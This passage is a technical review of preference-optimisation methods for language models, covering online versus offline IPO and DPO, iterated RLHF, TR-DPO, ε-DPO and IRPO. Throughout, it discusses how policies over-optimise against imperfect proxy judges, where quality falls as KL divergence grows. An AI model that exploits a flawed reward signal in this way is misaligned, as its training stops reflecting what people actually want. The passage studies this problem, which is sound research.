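In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether fresh samples reduce over-optimisation. Their four public datasets were TL;DR, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model as the gold preference model and used it to relabel every pair.

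Offline IPO trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. Online IPO used the same pairs to train a proxy preference model of the same size, which then labelled the policy's new answers. On 2,048 prompts, the gold model compared the final policies' answers with those of a policy trained online against the gold model itself. A win rate below 50% could therefore still be a good result.

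Under both methods, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference in peaks, a safer comparison than quality at equal KL divergence, was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap. Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three values of β and runs of up to 20,000 steps for offline IPO. They trained online IPO for 4,000 steps, using a single configuration that earlier work had tuned for summarisation.

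The gap is surprising because both methods learn from the same labelled pairs. The proxy preference model can generalise from those pairs to new answers, but it receives no extra information about how the gold model ranks answers.

### Why do fresh samples help?

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because the policy sees a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000, and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. They then shuffled the pairs, which kept the answers and labels the same but changed when the policy saw them. On most of the datasets, the shuffled data improved little on ordinary offline training. Coverage alone therefore cannot explain the gap, and neither can the proxy's labels. Chatbot Arena was a possible exception, where shuffled data came much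 closer to online training.

However, the samples don't have to come from exactly the current policy. Shuffling the data slightly made no difference, and only more thorough shuffling lowered performance. This fits the theory that samples from the current policy restore the gradient of the KL penalty, provided that slightly outdated samples restore most of it.

They tested several other explanations:

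- **Better answers.** Pairs written by the final online policy and labelled by the gold model improved an offline policy only slightly over its starting point, although the answers themselves were very good.
- **More accurate classification.** Proxy preference models classified 70% to 90% of the training pairs correctly, compared with about 70% at best for offline policies. But an offline policy's accuracy had little correlation with its win rate, and online policies wrote better answers while classifying fewer than half of the dataset's pairs correctly.
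- **The type of loss.** The gap generally remained when they replaced IPO with supervised training on the better answer in each pair. Chatbot Arena was again the exception.
- **Model size.** The gap narrowed only slowly as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters.

The evidence against the coverage explanation is weaker than the evidence against the others. With the supervised loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as training online. The gap between the two methods also shrank with larger policies on two of the three datasets tested. For current models, which are much larger and better trained than these T5 models, having the right answers in the data might matter more than when the model sees them.

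### Which answers should training sample?

If timing matters, a fixed dataset should work best when its answers resemble those the policy writes at the start of training. Tang and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained policies offline on pairs of answers from different models. Pairs from the starting model and an early online policy gave better results than pairs from an early and a late online policy. Both datasets contained clear differences in quality, but only the first included answers that the policy was likely to write when training began.

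Kim and colleagues, in their theory of how sampling affects DPO, emphasise the quality of the sampled answers. They show that one gradient step changes an answer's log-probability roughly in proportion to

(true win rate − win rate the policy implies) × frequency in the data

where both win rates are against the answers it is paired with. Suppose an answer truly wins 80% of its comparisons but the policy implies 50%. It receives an update 20 times as large if it makes up 20% of the data as it does at 1%. Purely online sampling therefore does little for a good answer that the policy seldom writes. Kim and colleagues recommend adding more high-quality answers, and repeating training in rounds so that both the samples and the reference model improve.

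This advice seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which training on the final online policy's answers gave poor results. But the theory leaves out how training on unfamiliar text affects a network's other answers. High-quality answers are probably most useful when they resemble ones the policy could already have produced.

Another option is to sample closer to the reference model. Calandriello and colleagues' IPO-MD samples each token using a weighted average of the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities. This should keep the answers closer to text that the preference model can judge. On news summaries, online IPO beat IPO-MD in 51.5% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the mixture made no clear difference to the best checkpoint. It might still help in a run that continues past its peak.

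### The judge can be wrong

Offline DPO can move probability to poor answers because the data doesn't cover them. In online DPO, the policy samples those answers once they become likely, and the preference model can rank them lower. This only works if the preference model ranks them correctly.

Suppose the preference labels favour a flawed answer over a good one 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, online DPO's target margin is then 22 nats in favour of the flawed answer. As that answer becomes more likely, the policy samples it more often and training reinforces the mistake, which brings back the feedback loop of RLHF.

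Tang and colleagues saw signs of this in their online runs. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's new answers fell as training went on and the answers became less like those the proxy had learned from. They suggest that this partly explains why online training also over-optimises.

### Retraining the judge

Developers can keep a reward model accurate by collecting new labels on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of this method with PPO. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy against it for 6,000 steps.

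In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and became negative. When each round's policy restarted from the supervised model, the gold score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round, but most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. In every round, the distributions of the two scores moved apart again at high KL divergence.

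Training the proxy on the pooled data from all rounds gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, since the last proxy had four times as much as the first. But a fourth-round proxy trained only on the newest 1,000 pairs also prevented the collapse, so the source of the answers matters as well as their number. The size of the improvement may not carry over to larger projects, because the first-round proxy had only 1,000 comparisons and was probably very weak, judging by Gao and colleagues' results with small datasets.

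The starting policy also mattered, and restarting from the supervised model each round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting part-way between the previous round's first and last policies worked better on average, but did not fix the runs that had over-optimised badly. So training with a better judge doesn't necessarily repair a policy already damaged by training with an earlier one.

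These experiments show that a fixed judge limits how much fresh samples can help. They used PPO with a very small KL penalty, so they do not establish how many rounds online DPO would need.

### Updating the reference model

Trust-region methods need no judge and no new samples. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, introduced versions of DPO, IPO and KTO called TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO. They update the reference model in one of two ways:

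- **Soft update.** After every training step, the new reference weights are α times the policy's weights plus 1 − α times the old reference weights. With α = 0.6, the original weights' share falls to about 1% after five steps.
- **Hard update.** Every τ steps, a copy of the policy replaces the reference model.

DPO's loss flattens as its margins grow, and Gorbatovski and colleagues think this makes it hard for the policy to recover once the probabilities of the dataset's answers start to fall. Copying the policy into the reference model resets every margin to zero, where the loss curves most.

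A reset could also undo the extra influence that wrong labels gain as margins grow, but it removes the restraint that large margins provide. A correctly labelled pair at βh = 3 gets about ten times as much weight after the reset, so training pushes the model further in a direction it has already learned. Similarly, if IPO's target is 50 nats, each reset moves it to 50 nats beyond the current margin.

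To see how this affects drift, suppose the reward is accurate and training reaches its optimum before each reset. Each stage multiplies the answers' probabilities by exp(r/β), apart from normalisation, so after k stages

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the original reference model. This is the policy that a fixed reference model would give with β divided by k. Five stages at β = 0.05 are equivalent to one at β = 0.01. In this ideal case, updating the reference model is just a gradual way of weakening the regularisation. Any further benefit must come from how real networks train.

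Gorbatovski and colleagues found that updating the reference model helped in the small tree experiment that Rafailov and colleagues had used. Across 100 runs, DPO and IPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while the versions with updates, TR-DPO and TR-IPO, moved it back and made the preferred sequence more likely. KTO did not over-optimise in this experiment, with or without updates.

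### The summarisation results

On TL;DR with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Gorbatovski and colleagues report that TR-DPO improves on DPO by 8.4%, TR-IPO on IPO by 14.3%, and TR-KTO on KTO by 15%. Each figure is the share of direct comparisons the TR method won minus the share it lost, with GPT-4 as judge, not an increase in the win rate against the human summaries. If ties count as half a win, TR-DPO won 54% of its comparisons, and TR-IPO and TR-KTO each won about 57%.

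All three figures come from hard updates. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, for every model size at α = 0.6 and τ = 512.

| Method | 2.8B, soft | 2.8B, hard | 6.9B, soft | 6.9B, hard | 12B, soft | 12B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO | +4.6 | +5.4 | −7.8 | +8.4 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| TR-IPO | −2.2 | +1.2 | −9.0 | +14.3 | −9.0 | +9.2 |
| TR-KTO | +4.0 | +6.4 | +6.8 | +15.0 | +0.2 | +16.6 |

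Each figure is based on 500 summaries and has a standard error of about 4 points. Hard updates improved the summaries in eight of the nine cases, which is fairly good evidence that they help, although the gain for DPO at 6.9 billion parameters is only about two standard errors. Soft updates made the summaries worse about as often as they improved them.

Updating the reference model too quickly made TR-DPO much worse than DPO. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, TR-DPO lost 60% of comparisons with DPO and won 30% when it replaced the reference model every 64 steps. With soft updates at α = 0.8, it lost 75% and won 19%.

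The best settings also vary between tasks. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Gorbatovski and colleagues used α = 0.8 and τ = 32, which are close to the settings that failed on TL;DR. In the Llama 3 experiments that started from the base model, hard updates raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.7%. They took the scores for ordinary DPO from another group's paper, whose set-up they had copied.

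### Less decline, or more drift?

A higher win rate after a normal run doesn't show that quality would hold up in a longer one. To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data at several values of β. They plotted quality against the KL divergence from the original supervised model, because divergence from the moving reference would have understated the drift. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness.

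At low KL divergence, the original and trust-region methods did about equally well. At higher KL divergence, the original methods' scores declined, while the trust-region versions stayed higher and reached a higher peak. This suggests that updating the reference model does more than let the policy drift, because quality was better at the same KL divergence. However, the differences were small, with the average scores of all the policies within about one point of each other.

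A test by a competing group was less favourable to TR-DPO. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the same dialogue data at four values of β, with a small ranking model as judge. Both forms of TR-DPO drifted further than DPO, and at equal KL divergence they did worse than the method Lee and colleagues were proposing. Both groups found that a moving reference allows more drift, but they disagree about how well the policy performs for a given amount of drift.

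Both groups varied β but did not follow policies through much longer runs. With a fixed reference model, a smaller β and more training tend to have similar effects. That may not hold for trust-region methods, because a longer run also includes more updates to the reference model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* gives reason for caution, because its runs that continued from the previous policy also reset the starting point for measuring drift each round, and they never recovered.

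### A separate β for each pair

Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, keeps the reference model fixed and adjusts β for each pair. It estimates whether a slightly smaller or larger β would separate the two answers better. Training a new policy for each β would be far too expensive, so it extrapolates from the current one. By the closed-form solution, the best policy for β/(1 + ε) is proportional to

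π(y|x) · (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^ε

The algorithm approximates this one token at a time, using values that DPO already computes. If the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one grows steadily as β shrinks, the pair gets the smaller value, β/(1 + ε). If the lead grows as β increases, the pair gets β/(1 − ε). The average of the batch's β values becomes the starting β for the next step.

For whole answers, the formula changes the lead by exactly εh, so the rule depends only on the sign of the margin. It lowers β for pairs the policy has already learned and raises β for pairs where the policy disagrees with the label. The token-by-token version can differ, but Lee and colleagues found that pairs assigned a larger β had smaller margins on average.

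Over long training, β therefore tends to fall as the policy learns more of the pairs. If every margin were positive and ε were 0.01, β would shrink by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps. A larger β also strengthens the gradient on pairs where the policy and label disagree, and late in training many of those labels may be wrong.

On Llama 3 Instruct, ε-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 43.5% for the better form of TR-DPO. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. When they tracked ε-DPO through training, a larger ε made both quality and KL divergence rise faster, but they report no run long enough to show whether quality later falls.

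### Is the reference model the right anchor?

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, argue that staying close to the reference model holds a policy back when that model is poor. They replace it with the "winning policy", a hypothetical model that would have written the preferred answers in the dataset. Their objective also rewards the policy for avoiding answers that the corresponding losing policy would write. If π_win and π_lose are these two policies, the optimum is

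π(y|x) ∝ (π_win(y|x) / π_lose(y|x)) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Nobody can compute either policy's probabilities, so Jang and colleagues train a classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. If the classifier gives an answer probability d of being preferred, d/(1 − d) estimates the ratio. The resulting loss resembles SimPO's, but with a separate target for each pair instead of the fixed γ.

In theory, the ratio constrains the policy much less than a reference model does. Suppose both hypothetical policies give a string of nonsense a probability of e^(−200). The ratio is 1, the same as for an ordinary answer that both often produce, so the formula does not penalise the nonsense for being unlikely. DPO's formula would multiply the nonsense's weight by the tiny probability the reference model gives it. IRPO starts from a fine-tuned model that almost never produces nonsense, but its objective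 does little to keep the policy close to that model.

Jang and colleagues report each method's best-tuned results on chat benchmarks, but they do not plot results against KL divergence or test longer training. Their largest gain over DPO is 15.4 points in the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with Mistral Instruct.

| Method, Mistral Instruct | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
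| DPO | 22.7% | 25.4% |
| IRPO | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| IRPO with length normalisation | 29.4% | 28.0% |

The gain falls to 2.7 points after correction for length. Most of it therefore seems to come from longer answers.
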